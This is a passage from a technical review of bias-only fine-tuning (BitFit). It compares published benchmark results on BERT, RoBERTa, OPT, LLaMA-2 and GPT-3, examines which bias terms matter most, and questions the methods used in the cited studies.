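| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 7,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is favourable | 67,000 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| QQP | whether two questions are duplicates | 364,000 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
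| MNLI (matched) | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 393,000 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

On BERT-base, BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on the small datasets RTE (72.3 vs. 70.5) and CoLA (58.8 vs. 56.4), but lower on the large datasets MNLI (81.4 vs. 83.5) and QQP (84.0 vs. 87.1). RTE and MNLI both test implication, and MRPC and QQP both test whether two texts mean the same. In each pair, BitFit did better on the small dataset and full fine-tuning did better on the large one, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to differences in the kind of task.

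BitFit's losses on large datasets are better supported than its gains on small ones. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a lead of 1.8 points is about five answers. On BERT-large, BitFit's RTE score had a standard deviation of 3.7 across seeds, larger than its lead. The advantage on small tasks also disappears on the test data. Averaged over RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA, BERT-large scored 79.7 with BitFit and 78.7 with full fine-tuning in validation. Its test average was 76.5 with BitFit, compared with 76.6 and 76.9 for the two published full fine-tuning runs.

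Ben-Zaken and colleagues then varied the amount of data within one task. They trained BERT-base on increasingly large subsets of SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions whose answers the model must mark in a passage. BitFit gave more exactly correct answers than full fine-tuning with the small subsets, but full fine-tuning overtook it as the subsets grew. This is the clearest evidence for the pattern because the task stays the same.

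Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, tested the pattern independently with RoBERTa-base on twelve tasks. They had noticed that many researchers used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the final score. In a trial on RTE, this practice raised prefix tuning's score by about nine points and BitFit's by at most 1.4. In their main experiment, they used separate data for these two purposes and ran each method with 10 or 20 seeds.

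| Training examples | Tasks | BitFit | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 | 3 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| over 10,000 | 4 | 90.1 | 91.3 |

As in the 2021 results, BitFit has an advantage on small datasets, but the advantage ends at a smaller dataset size. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference on any task with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the range in which BitFit had led on BERT. The advantage below 1,000 examples comes almost entirely from one dataset, CB, where BitFit scored 81.1 and full fine-tuning 70.0. On the second task, COPA, the scores were 56.7 and 54.7, where guessing would score about 50. On the third, WSC, every run of both methods scored exactly 63.46, which suggests that the models had learned nothing and gave the same answer each time.

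BitFit was also erratic on RTE, where its mean was 70.7 with a standard deviation of 10.8, compared with 73.8 and 3.2 for full fine-tuning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues had described BitFit's training as much more stable than full fine-tuning, but in their own BERT-large results BitFit already varied more between seeds on both RTE and QNLI. On a dataset of this size, it is probably worth training BitFit with several seeds and keeping the run that does best on held-out data.

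*Empirical Analysis of Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, by Doering, Gorlla and colleagues (2024), adds little evidence on whether scarce data favours BitFit. They trained BERT-base on 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of CoLA, MRPC and STS-B for up to 20 epochs. On CoLA, BitFit matched full fine-tuning with 30% and 100% of the data and beat it with 50% and 70%. If scarce data favoured BitFit, its lead should have been largest at 30% (about 2,550 sentences). The scores appear only as curves, without any measure of variation between seeds. Doering and colleagues call the small-data findings "not entirely conclusive", although their abstract is more confident.

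Each method also ran for ten minutes on the same graphics card, enough for six to eight epochs. On CoLA, BitFit started more slowly, but by the sixth minute it had passed full fine-tuning, whose score was declining. On the other two tasks the curves were almost parallel. So BitFit's need for more epochs did not put it at a disadvantage here.

### Training on a few dozen examples

A new classification layer is hard to train on only a few dozen examples because it starts from random values. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) avoided adding one by turning each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, they added "It was" and a blank after a film review, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible". Models such as RoBERTa learn to fill in blanks during pretraining, so they need no new layer, and BitFit trains only the biases.

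They trained RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxl, a related encoder, on 16 examples per label, and used another 16 per label to decide when to stop. They repeated this with ten random samples of examples for each of eight tasks. The scores for RoBERTa-large were:

| Task | BitFit | All parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| CB | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| MNLI (matched) | 69.3 | 66.5 |
| MRPC | 69.7 | 74.1 |
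| QNLI | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| QQP | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| RTE | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 92.6 |

Logan and colleagues test every pair of methods on each dataset for a significant difference. The method that beats the most others wins that dataset, with ties allowed. With RoBERTa, BitFit won six times and full training won three times, while with ALBERT each won eight times. The researchers conclude that updating hundreds of millions of parameters on so few examples is suboptimal.

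The raw scores support a weaker conclusion. BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of the eight RoBERTa tasks and lower on the other four, and its mean was 72.6, compared with 72.1 for full fine-tuning. On ALBERT the means were 74.2 and 74.1. How the task was posed mattered far more than which parameters were trained, since full fine-tuning of RoBERTa with an ordinary classifier averaged only 61.3. BitFit's advantage in this setting is that it gives the same accuracy with about a thousandth of the storage.

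All these models are small by current standards. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that BitFit succeeds only on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Tagging and the gap between training and test scores

The data-size pattern does not appear in part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels every word as a noun, verb and so on. Full fine-tuning and BitFit both scored 97.2 on BERT-base and 97.4 on BERT-large, and on RoBERTa-base they scored 97.2 and 97.1 respectively. Ben-Zaken and colleagues ran this test to check that BitFit also works when the model must make a decision for each word. It does, but the scores are so close to the ceiling that a difference between the methods could hardly have shown up.

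The BitFit paper reports that full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training data, while BitFit had a much smaller gap between training and test scores. Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured this gap with RoBERTa-base on four tasks and found 4.0 points for full fine-tuning and 0.7 for BitFit. But BitFit's test score was also 1.6 points lower, so its training score was about 5 points lower. Its gap was smaller because it fitted the training data less closely.

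Fitting less closely should help when data is scarce, and Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical argument for this. They ask how much the loss on one training example changes if training omits that example. A model that overfits depends heavily on individual examples, so the change is large. Under certain assumptions about the loss, they prove that the average change is at most

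```
2ρ² / ((Λ_min + 2(1 − p)) · n)
```

where n is the number of training examples, p is the share of parameters that training may change, ρ limits how steeply the loss can vary, and Λ_min is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. Lowering p makes the bound smaller, and this in turn tightens a second bound, on the error on new data. Fu and colleagues add that this works only until the model has too few trainable parameters to fit the task.

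The formula is consistent with the data-size pattern because n is in the denominator, so the benefit of training few parameters shrinks as the dataset grows, while the error from a poor fit remains. But it explains very little about BitFit in particular. The term 2(1 − p) is 1.998 for BitFit and 1.8 for a method that trains 10% of the model, so the bound is similar for methods that differ a hundredfold in the number of parameters they train. It is also only an upper limit, and the actual error may be far below it.

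### Training equally many random parameters

To test whether any 100,000 parameters would do as well as the biases, Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained an equal number of parameters drawn at random from the whole of BERT-base.

| Trained parameters | GLUE validation average |
|---|---|
| classifier only | 62.1 |
| random single entries | 78.5 |
| random whole rows or columns | 79.5 |
| all biases | 82.4 |

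BitFit beat both sets of randomly chosen parameters on every task, and training only two kinds of bias also did better than either set. But the random sets achieved 81% and 86% of BitFit's improvement over training the classifier alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting a small number of parameters somewhere in the network, and choosing biases rather than random parameters adds three or four points.

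Even those points may be due to the learning rate. The appendix to the BitFit paper lists learning rates for bias-only and full fine-tuning but not for the random sets. Ploner and Akbik searched for the best rate separately for each method and task. On film reviews, the best rate for a random subset was 7e-3, ten times BitFit's best rate and seven times the highest that Ben-Zaken and colleagues tried for biases. Ploner and Akbik argue that parameters with small gradients affect the model less when they change, so they need larger steps.

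With tuned learning rates, the difference between random subsets and BitFit was not significant. Over four tasks, random subsets averaged 93.0, BitFit 92.7, LoRA 93.5 and full fine-tuning 94.3. Ploner and Akbik trained for only two or four epochs, whereas BitFit needed up to eight on most GLUE tasks, so longer runs might have helped BitFit, and perhaps the random subsets too.

*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) also suggests that biases are not uniquely effective parameters to train. On the smallest of its three models, training a random 0.01% of the parameters gave an average of 60.6 over eleven tasks, compared with 60.9 for BitFit, which trained 0.066%. Biases are still a convenient choice, because their gradients take few resources to compute and there is no need to store a list of which positions were trained.

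### Does fine-tuning expose knowledge or add it?

Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results as support for the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining and does not teach the model much new about language. On this view, training so few parameters can work about as well as full fine-tuning only if the ability is already in the pretrained weights.

Training few parameters does not necessarily mean learning little. BERT-base has far fewer biases than weights, but BitFit still trains about 40 parameters for each of the roughly 2,500 yes-or-no labels in RTE's training set. Williams and colleagues also found that bias training can succeed in networks with random weights, which have no pretrained knowledge to expose.

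The small number of training examples is better evidence than the small number of trained parameters that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining. In experiments by Logan and colleagues, frozen RoBERTa-large with a prompt scored 48.0 on MNLI, which has three possible answers. Training the biases on 48 examples raised the score to 69.3. Forty-eight sentence pairs are too few to teach what implies what in English, so the model must have learned most of that in pretraining. Full fine-tuning reached 66.5 with the same number of examples, so this argument does not depend on BitFit.

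The hypothesis that fine-tuning only exposes knowledge from pretraining becomes less convincing as the training set grows. RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, scored 84.8 on MNLI when Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained its biases on all 393,000 examples. The additional data therefore added at least 15 points, even though training could still change only the biases and a classifier. This gain fits the hypothesis if a model "knows" whatever some setting of its biases can produce. But by that definition, a random network knows how to read handwritten digits, so the hypothesis would no longer be about pretraining.

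BitFit performs worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If fine-tuning only exposed existing knowledge, and training the biases were enough to expose it, full fine-tuning should not outperform BitFit when there is more data. On QQP, full fine-tuning of BERT-base gained 24.7 points over training the classifier alone, and BitFit gained 21.6. On MNLI, the gains were 41.1 and 39.0. BitFit therefore achieved 87% of the full fine-tuning gain on QQP and 95% on MNLI. The remainder could come from new knowledge that only the weights can store or from existing knowledge that training the biases cannot expose, and these scores don't show which. Fine-tuning may still mainly expose existing knowledge, but this comparison does not establish that.

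Freezing the weights does not keep the model's earlier abilities intact. Ploner and Akbik tested how well fine-tuned models could still predict missing words, after training a new output layer for the task. The score fell by 0.12 after BitFit but only by 0.06 after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a method that trains few parameters has to change each one more drastically, which disturbs the rest of the network. The damage did not last when they then fully fine-tuned the models on a second task. Models that had gone through BitFit scored only 0.003 below a fresh pretrained model, about the same as those that had gone through full fine-tuning. With BitFit, a user can also undo the damage completely by restoring the original biases.

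## Which bias terms change most and which matter most

BitFit trains eight kinds of bias, which do not contribute equally. Researchers have compared them by measuring how far each kind moves when all are trained together, and by training one kind alone and testing the model. The two methods can rank the biases differently. In BERT-base, the query bias moves further than the value bias, but training only the value bias gives better scores than training only the query bias.

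### How far each bias moves

Ben-Zaken and colleagues fine-tuned all the biases of BERT-base and compared each vector before and after training. Their measure is the mean absolute change per dimension. For a bias b with d entries that training turns into b′, it is

```
(|b′_1 − b_1| + |b′_2 − b_2| + ... + |b′_d − b_d|) / d
```

If a bias vector changes from (0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.0) to (0.2, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0), two of its four entries move by 0.1 each, so the mean absolute change is 0.05. Dividing by the number of entries, d, makes the intermediate MLP bias, b_m2, comparable with the other biases, which have only a quarter as many entries.

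On RTE, the query bias b_q and the intermediate MLP bias b_m2 changed the most. The key bias b_k, which has no effect in BERT, did not change. The plots for CoLA, MRPC and STS-B look very similar. These four tasks have the smallest datasets in GLUE, so the pattern could differ on larger ones.

How far a bias moves is a poor guide to how useful it is, partly because of the optimizer. AdamW divides the running average of each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. An entry therefore moves far if its gradient keeps the same sign, even if the gradient is tiny and the entry hardly affects the loss.

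The same distance can also have very different effects in different parts of the network. If sharp attention makes a model insensitive to small changes in b_q, then b_q has to move far to affect the output, and a large change could even be a sign that b_q has little influence. Redundancy between biases also affects how far they move. A value bias and an attention output bias can add the same constants, so when both are trainable, each needs to move less than it would alone.

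### Training one or two kinds of bias

Ben-Zaken and colleagues then trained only the two kinds of bias term that had changed the most, first together and then separately. Each run also trained a classifier, and the last row shows the result of training the classifier alone.

| Trained biases | Bias parameters | GLUE average | RTE | CoLA | MNLI (matched) | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 101,376 | 82.4 | 72.3 | 58.8 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
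| b_q and b_m2 | 46,080 | 81.1 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| b_m2 | 36,864 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 79.9 | 82.1 |
| b_q | 9,216 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 49.1 | 74.4 | 80.6 |
| none | 0 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 31.9 | 42.4 | 62.4 |

Training all the biases improved the average by 20.3 points over training the classifier alone. Training only b_m2 and b_q achieved 94% of that improvement, b_m2 alone 88%, and b_q alone 71%. Ben-Zaken and colleagues describe the pair's results as only marginally lower than those of all the biases, which is fair for large datasets such as QQP. On RTE, however, the pair scored 3.7 points lower than all the biases, which turned BitFit's 1.8-point lead over full fine-tuning into a 1.9-point deficit. With BERT-base, BitFit had beaten full fine-tuning on four small tasks, but the pair did so only on CoLA.

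Ben-Zaken and colleagues conclude that both kinds of bias are essential because training either one alone did substantially worse. But pairing either one with a different bias might have worked just as well. To show that b_q is essential, one would have to train every bias except b_q and see the score fall.

The comparison is also uneven because b_m2 has four times as many parameters as b_q. The researchers chose which biases to test by how much they had changed, so their test could not reveal a bias that changes little but works well. They did not train b_v, either output bias, or either normalization bias on its own.

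### A measure that combines length and angle

Huang and colleagues, whose BEFT paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, compared b_v with b_q and b_k. They also proposed a different measure of change, because they had noticed that b_v gave better accuracy than b_q even though b_q moved further. Their measure takes account of both the length of the bias vector and its direction. For one layer, with α as the angle between the old vector b and the new vector b′, it is

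```
1 − (b · b′) / max(‖b‖², ‖b′‖²)
    =  1 − cos α × (shorter length / longer length)
```

and the score for a kind of bias is the average over all layers. An unchanged vector scores 0, one that turns by a right angle scores 1, and one that reverses without changing length scores 2. Some examples with vectors of length two show how this differs from the mean absolute change:

| Before | After | Mean absolute change | BEFT measure |
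|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0.001) | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the second entry grows by 1. The long vector hardly turns and scores almost 0, while the short one turns by 84 degrees and scores almost 1. The BEFT measure is therefore relative, and a kind of bias whose vectors are short before training will score high after moderate movement. The last row shows a more serious limitation, which is that any change to a bias that starts at zero scores exactly 1. The measure therefore cannot rank biases that a user has added to a bias-free model such as LLaMA-2.

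Huang and colleagues compared three rankings of b_q, b_k and b_v. The magnitude ranking adds up the absolute changes in each vector. This gives the same order as Ben-Zaken and colleagues' measure because the three vectors are equally long in BERT. The Fisher ranking averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label over the training examples, with the bias at its pretrained value. This average estimates how sensitive the predictions are to each bias.

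On SST-2 and CoLA, the magnitude ranking always put b_q first, although b_v gave better scores. On STS-B, it put b_v first with little data and b_q first with more. The BEFT measure selected b_v on every GLUE task and at every data size in the main table. The Fisher ranking also put b_v first on SST-2, but Huang and colleagues criticize it because it doesn't change as the amount of data grows, while the accuracy gap between b_v and b_q does. This stability is expected, because the formula takes an average at fixed parameter values, and adding examples from the same dataset barely changes that average.

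This is limited support for the new measure. Since b_k has no effect in BERT, the only choice is between b_q and b_v, and always choosing b_v would have done equally well. Using the measure also requires training all the biases first, so it cannot avoid that training run. Huang and colleagues recommend in the end that users skip the measurement and train b_v directly.

### Value and query biases in BERT-type models

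For that recommendation, the scores from training each bias alone are more important than the measure. The low-data setting used 1,000 examples for the largest GLUE tasks and about 300 for the smallest, and the high-data setting used up to 11,000. These are the average scores for BERT-base:

| Trained bias | Low data | Medium data | High data |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_v | 64.5 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| b_q | 57.8 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
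| b_k | 53.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Training b_k in BERT amounts to training only the classifier, so the bottom row is a baseline. With little data, training b_v beat it by 11.0 points and training b_q by 4.3. The baseline falls with more data because of one task, QQP, where the F1 score for b_k dropped from 60.5 to 0.0 with medium data. A classifier gets that score if it never correctly identifies a duplicate. Without QQP, the baseline rises from 52.7 to 56.7 and then falls slightly to 55.1.

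Huang and colleagues emphasize low-data settings, but b_v's overall lead over b_q was similar at all three training-set sizes (6.7, 7.5 and 7.0 points). With more data, the lead narrowed on SST-2 from 5.8 points to 2.3 but grew on matched MNLI from 3.7 to 14.4. Even the high-data setting uses only 9,000 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples.

The same order mostly held for larger and related encoders. With BERT-large on 1,000 film reviews, b_v scored 89.2, b_q 83.8 and b_k 69.3. With RoBERTa-base, b_v and b_q were closer, at 88.6 and 87.0. On WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, b_q was no better than b_k on either model, so training b_q added nothing to the classifier.

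Another experiment shows how noisy the individual scores are. Huang and colleagues tried to compress the biases, for example by arranging a bias vector's 768 entries as a 24 × 32 matrix and training the update as the product of two smaller matrices, as in LoRA. On SST-2, five ways of training b_k scored between 76.9 and 81.7. Training b_k can affect BERT's predictions only through the classifier, so the range of nearly five points must come from chance or differences in training settings. The ordinary b_q run scored 80.0, which is within that range.

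The most compact matrix version, with 32 trainable numbers per layer, scored 82.2 for b_v and 81.7 for b_k, so b_v contributed almost nothing there. A version with 448 numbers per layer scored 85.0 for b_v, close to the full vector's 85.8.

Repeated runs give stronger evidence of b_v's lead. Over three seeds on SST-2, b_v averaged 83.9, b_q 75.6 and b_k 72.6, with standard deviations of 1.4, 4.4 and 4.6. With ten seeds, the differences between b_v and b_q and between b_q and b_k were both significant at p < 0.0001. On CoLA, b_v averaged 40.2, b_q 27.5 and b_k 4.1, and three seeds were enough for significance.

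Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three biases on each task, and running more seeds cannot correct for a badly chosen rate. For BERT-base, their rates are the ones that worked best when Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained all the biases together. Training one kind of bias alone may require a higher rate. If b_q does have to change more than b_v to have an effect, a shared rate puts it at a disadvantage. b_v works better at these rates in the existing results, but a separate search for each bias might reduce the gap.

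### Training b_v compared with training everything

Using 300 RTE examples and three seeds, Huang and colleagues also compared b_v with larger sets of parameters and with a random selection of as many parameters as b_v has.

| Trained parameters | Share of BERT-base | Runtime (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_v | 0.01% | 132.9 | 58.5 ± 1.9 |
| random selection | 0.01% | 659.6 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |
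| all biases | 0.09% | 144.9 | 56.4 ± 2.9 |
| all parameters | 100% | 206.1 | 57.5 ± 2.2 |

The value bias has the highest mean, but its lead over training all the biases is about six correct answers out of 277, well within the variation between seeds. RTE has two possible answers, so these accuracies show that none of the models had learned much, and comparing them can't show whether b_v is as good as full fine-tuning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues reached 72.3 by training all the biases on the full dataset of 2,500 examples. Huang and colleagues report accuracy after the last epoch, whereas Ben-Zaken and colleagues say they report the best validation accuracy reached during training.

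The random selection took five times as long as b_v, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inefficient sampling. Using b_v instead of all biases saved only 8% of the runtime. It also reduced bias storage per task from about 0.4 MB to 0.04 MB, which would matter only when storing biases for a very large number of tasks. For most users of BERT-type models, these savings are too small to justify giving up the other biases without first testing b_v on their own data.

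### Results on decoders

Huang and colleagues added no classifier to the decoders, so the scores reflect changes in the model itself. They usually trained on 1,000 examples. OPT already has attention biases, while the other models in the table needed new ones. SST-2 scores are accuracies and SQuAD scores are F1.

| Model | Task | b_v | b_q | b_k | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | SST-2 | 93.1 | 72.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
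| OPT-1.3B | SQuAD | 79.8 | 69.3 | 24.2 | 27.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | SST-2 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | SQuAD | 86.9 | 75.5 | 37.4 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | SST-2 | 94.9 | 90.0 | 68.0 | not reported |
| LLaMA-2-7B | SQuAD | 89.4 | 88.0 | 82.0 | not reported |
| GPT-J-6B | SST-2 | 92.8 | 88.3 | 63.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | SST-2 | 76.9 | 67.4 | 60.3 | not reported |

Training b_k in OPT changed the scores little, as expected from the algebra for a model without rotary position encoding. Across both OPT models and all eleven tasks, the b_k score exactly equalled the untuned score in half of the 22 cases and never differed by more than 3.0 points. The largest differences were on SQuAD, DROP and CB. Rounding errors may explain at least some of them, since a tiny numerical change can switch the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens and so alter the rest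 of a written answer.

Compared with tuning b_v, tuning b_q looks more useful for SQuAD than for the film reviews in SST-2. On OPT-1.3B, its improvement over the untuned model was 80% of that from b_v on SQuAD, but only 48% on SST-2. SQuAD requires the model to find a span of text in a passage, and a bias that changes which tokens receive attention may suit that task better than judging the tone of a review. Two tasks are too few to be sure, and part of the SQuAD gain probably comes from learning to give short answers.

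Some of the other OPT results are weaker evidence than they seem. On WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, tuning b_v gave 63.5 on both models, compared with 44.2 and 37.5 for b_k. But Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa models also scored 63.5, apparently by always giving the same answer. On CB, which has only 56 validation examples, the main table lists 96.4 for b_v on OPT-6.7B, but the mean over three seeds was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 10.5.

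The learning rate matters here too. With COPA's 400 training examples, batches of eight and five epochs, training takes 250 steps. At the listed rate of 1e-4, an Adam-type optimizer could move each bias entry by only about 0.025 in total. On SST-2, the rate was ten times higher and training took 625 steps, so an entry could move by about 0.6. On COPA, OPT-1.3B scored 77.0 with b_v tuned, 74.0 with b_q tuned and 75.0 untuned. These scores may be similar only because the biases barely moved.

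Huang and colleagues do not report how the untuned LLaMA-2-7B performs with the same prompts, so the true gains from tuning b_k, b_q and b_v are unknown. LLaMA-2 uses rotary encoding, which lets a key bias affect the output, and its b_k score of 82.0 on SQuAD is far above OPT's. But LLaMA-2-7B is a stronger model than OPT-6.7B, so its b_k scores of 68.0 and 82.0 could be close to its starting scores.

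The variation between seeds is weak evidence that b_k has some effect in LLaMA-2. On SST-2, the b_k runs had a standard deviation of 0.0 with both OPT models, as expected if training changed nothing, but 0.4 with LLaMA-2. That is only three or four reviews out of 872 and could be due to rounding. Setting the trained key biases back to zero restores the original model, which could easily be tested on the same questions to get a baseline.

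On SST-2, b_v led b_q by less in all three rotary models than in the OPT model of similar size. The lead was 4.9 points in LLaMA-2-7B and 4.5 in GPT-J-6B, compared with 14.9 in OPT-6.7B. It was 9.5 points in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, compared with 20.4 in OPT-1.3B. Rotary encoding may help b_q by letting it favour particular distances between tokens, but the models also differ in their pretraining data and probably in their untuned accuracy, which could explain the smaller leads instead.

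All these decoder results come from one research group, which did not train any MLP biases. Huang and colleagues cite *BitFit+* (2024), by Weng, Kerrigan and Yang, as earlier evidence that different bias terms contribute differently. According to its subtitle, *BitFit+* also trains the gains of the normalization layers, so it goes beyond bias-only fine-tuning.

### Choosing individual entries

The experiments so far trained or froze whole kinds of bias. Lawton, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search for Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, let an algorithm choose from all the biases of RoBERTa-large, about 273,000 numbers. They first trained every bias and estimated how much the training loss would rise if they undid each change. For a change θ in one entry, the estimate is

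```
−θ × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)
```

averaged over all training steps. Estimates taken only at the end of training were too noisy to beat a random choice. The algorithm then discarded the least useful changes until it met a fixed parameter budget, and trained the remaining biases again from their pretrained values.

In one version the algorithm had to keep or discard whole bias vectors, and in the other it could choose individual entries. These are the average GLUE validation scores, with 86.7 for all biases and 88.2 for full fine-tuning:

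| Parameter budget | Whole vectors | Individual entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| 25,000 | 74.3 | 84.6 |
| 50,000 | 78.6 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| 200,000 | 86.4 | 86.5 |

Tuning individual entries worked much better at small budgets, and tuning 18% of the biases worked almost as well as tuning all of them. Lawton and colleagues conclude that the useful biases are spread throughout the network. They did not report results for 50,000 biases chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the selection. Ploner and Akbik's results with random subsets suggest that randomly chosen biases could perform fairly close to selected ones.

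When the algorithm selected whole vectors, it clearly favored the intermediate MLP biases (b_m2) in the middle layers. This may reflect the size of b_m2 rather than its importance, because the algorithm scored each vector by summing the estimates for all its entries. In RoBERTa-large, b_m2 has 4,096 entries per layer and the other biases have 1,024, so b_m2 would get a higher total even if its entries were no more useful. When the algorithm selected entries individually, it still weakly favored the middle layers but did not favor any type of bias. The key bias should be an exception, because the algebra shows that its gradient is zero.

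Spreading the trained biases over many layers may also matter. A budget of 10,000 parameters covers at most two b_m2 vectors, or nine shorter ones, in RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers. Training within that budget gave an average of 56.8. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained about as many parameters in the smaller BERT-base, using b_q in every layer, and reached 76.6. The models and training settings differ, but the weaker model's 20-point lead suggests that concentrating the changes in a few layers hurts performance.

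### Comparing b_v and b_m2 fairly

The BEFT results contradict the assumption that the biases that move the most are the best ones to train. In BERT-base, b_q moves further than b_v and has exactly as many parameters, but it does worse when trained alone. The results do not contradict Ben-Zaken and colleagues' finding about the MLP, because Huang and colleagues never trained b_m2. That leaves b_v and b_m2 as the strongest candidates, and no experiment has compared them directly. Their published scores aren't comparable either, because Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained b_m2 on complete datasets and Huang and colleagues trained b_v on small samples.

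A fair comparison of b_v and b_m2 would train the same number of parameters for each. In BERT-base, b_v has 768 entries per layer, or 9,216 in total. The simplest way to match this is to train 768 randomly chosen entries of b_m2 in each layer, and to repeat the test with several random selections. Training all of b_m2 in only three layers would also give 9,216 parameters, but the comparison would then differ in the number of layers trained as well as the kind of bias. Another option is to train 768 numbers per layer and use a fixed random matrix to turn them into changes to all 3,072 entries of b_m2, so that the bias of every hidden unit can change.

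Each version would need its own learning-rate search and about ten seeds, with b_k as a control. MNLI would suit this test because it has nearly 10,000 matched validation examples, and the training set could range from 1,000 examples to all 393,000. If b_m2 still performed best at 9,216 parameters, the likely reason would be its position before the nonlinear function. If it performed best only with all 36,864, its length would be the main reason for its strong result in the BitFit paper. The entry-by-entry results from Lawton and colleagues suggest the second outcome, at least for encoders. OPT would be a good decoder for the same test because it has biases in both its attention and MLP blocks.

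Experiments that leave out one kind of bias at a time would also be useful, but their results would be easy to misread because some biases are redundant. Freezing b_v while training everything else would probably reduce performance very little, because the attention output bias can add the same constants. Measuring what those constants contribute would require freezing every bias that can supply them.

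## Does the gap to full fine-tuning close as models grow

BERT-large has about 350 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 500 times as many. Two claims disagree about whether bias-only tuning catches up with full fine-tuning as models grow across this range. One is that it should, because larger models need to change fewer parameters to learn a task. The other is from *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues), which says that BitFit "significantly underperforms" full fine-tuning and other parameter-efficient methods on models with more than a billion parameters. The three papers it cites only partly support this.

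### Why larger models might need fewer changes

The first claim goes back to Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020). As Lialin and colleagues describe their method, it trains a short vector θ_k of k numbers, and a fixed transform F expands this vector into a change to all the model's parameters:

```
θ = θ_0 + F(θ_k)
```

Here θ_0 stands for the pretrained parameters. Larger models, and models with longer pretraining, needed a smaller k to reach the same fine-tuning performance.

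Based on parameter counts alone, bias-only tuning should benefit from larger models. A BERT layer of width d has 11d biases and 12d² weights, a ratio of 11/(12d), and OPT and GPT-3 have the same proportions.

| Model | Width | Layers | Biases in the layers | Ratio to the layers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 12 | 101,376 | 0.119% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 540,672 | 0.045% |
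| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 1,441,792 | 0.022% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 12,976,128 | 0.0075% |

From BERT-base to GPT-3, the share of parameters that are biases falls by a factor of 16, but the number of biases grows by a factor of 128. If larger models need to change fewer parameters during fine-tuning, the smaller share is not a handicap, because they have far more biases to train.

The result does not carry over directly to biases. The transform F spreads every trained number over the whole network, including the weights, whereas a bias adds a constant in one place. Fine-tuning a very large model might require changing only a few thousand numbers, but some of those might have to be weights. Only experiments can show whether biases are the right parameters to change.

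### GPT-3: ahead on one task, behind on two

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained all the biases of GPT-3 as a baseline for their own method, using the full training sets of MNLI, WikiSQL and SAMSum. WikiSQL has 56,355 examples of semantic parsing, in which the model reads a question and a table's column structure and writes a matching database query. SAMSum has 14,732 staged chat conversations for the model to summarize.

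| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MNLI (matched) | SAMSum (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,255.8M | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 / 28.0 / 44.5 |
| BitFit | 14.2M | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 / 27.4 / 43.5 |
| LoRA, small | 4.7M | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 / 29.8 / 45.9 |
| LoRA, large | 37.7M | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 / 29.2 / 45.1 |

The 14.2 million figure is slightly higher than the earlier count of 13.0 million biases. One more vector of length 12,288 per layer would account for the difference.

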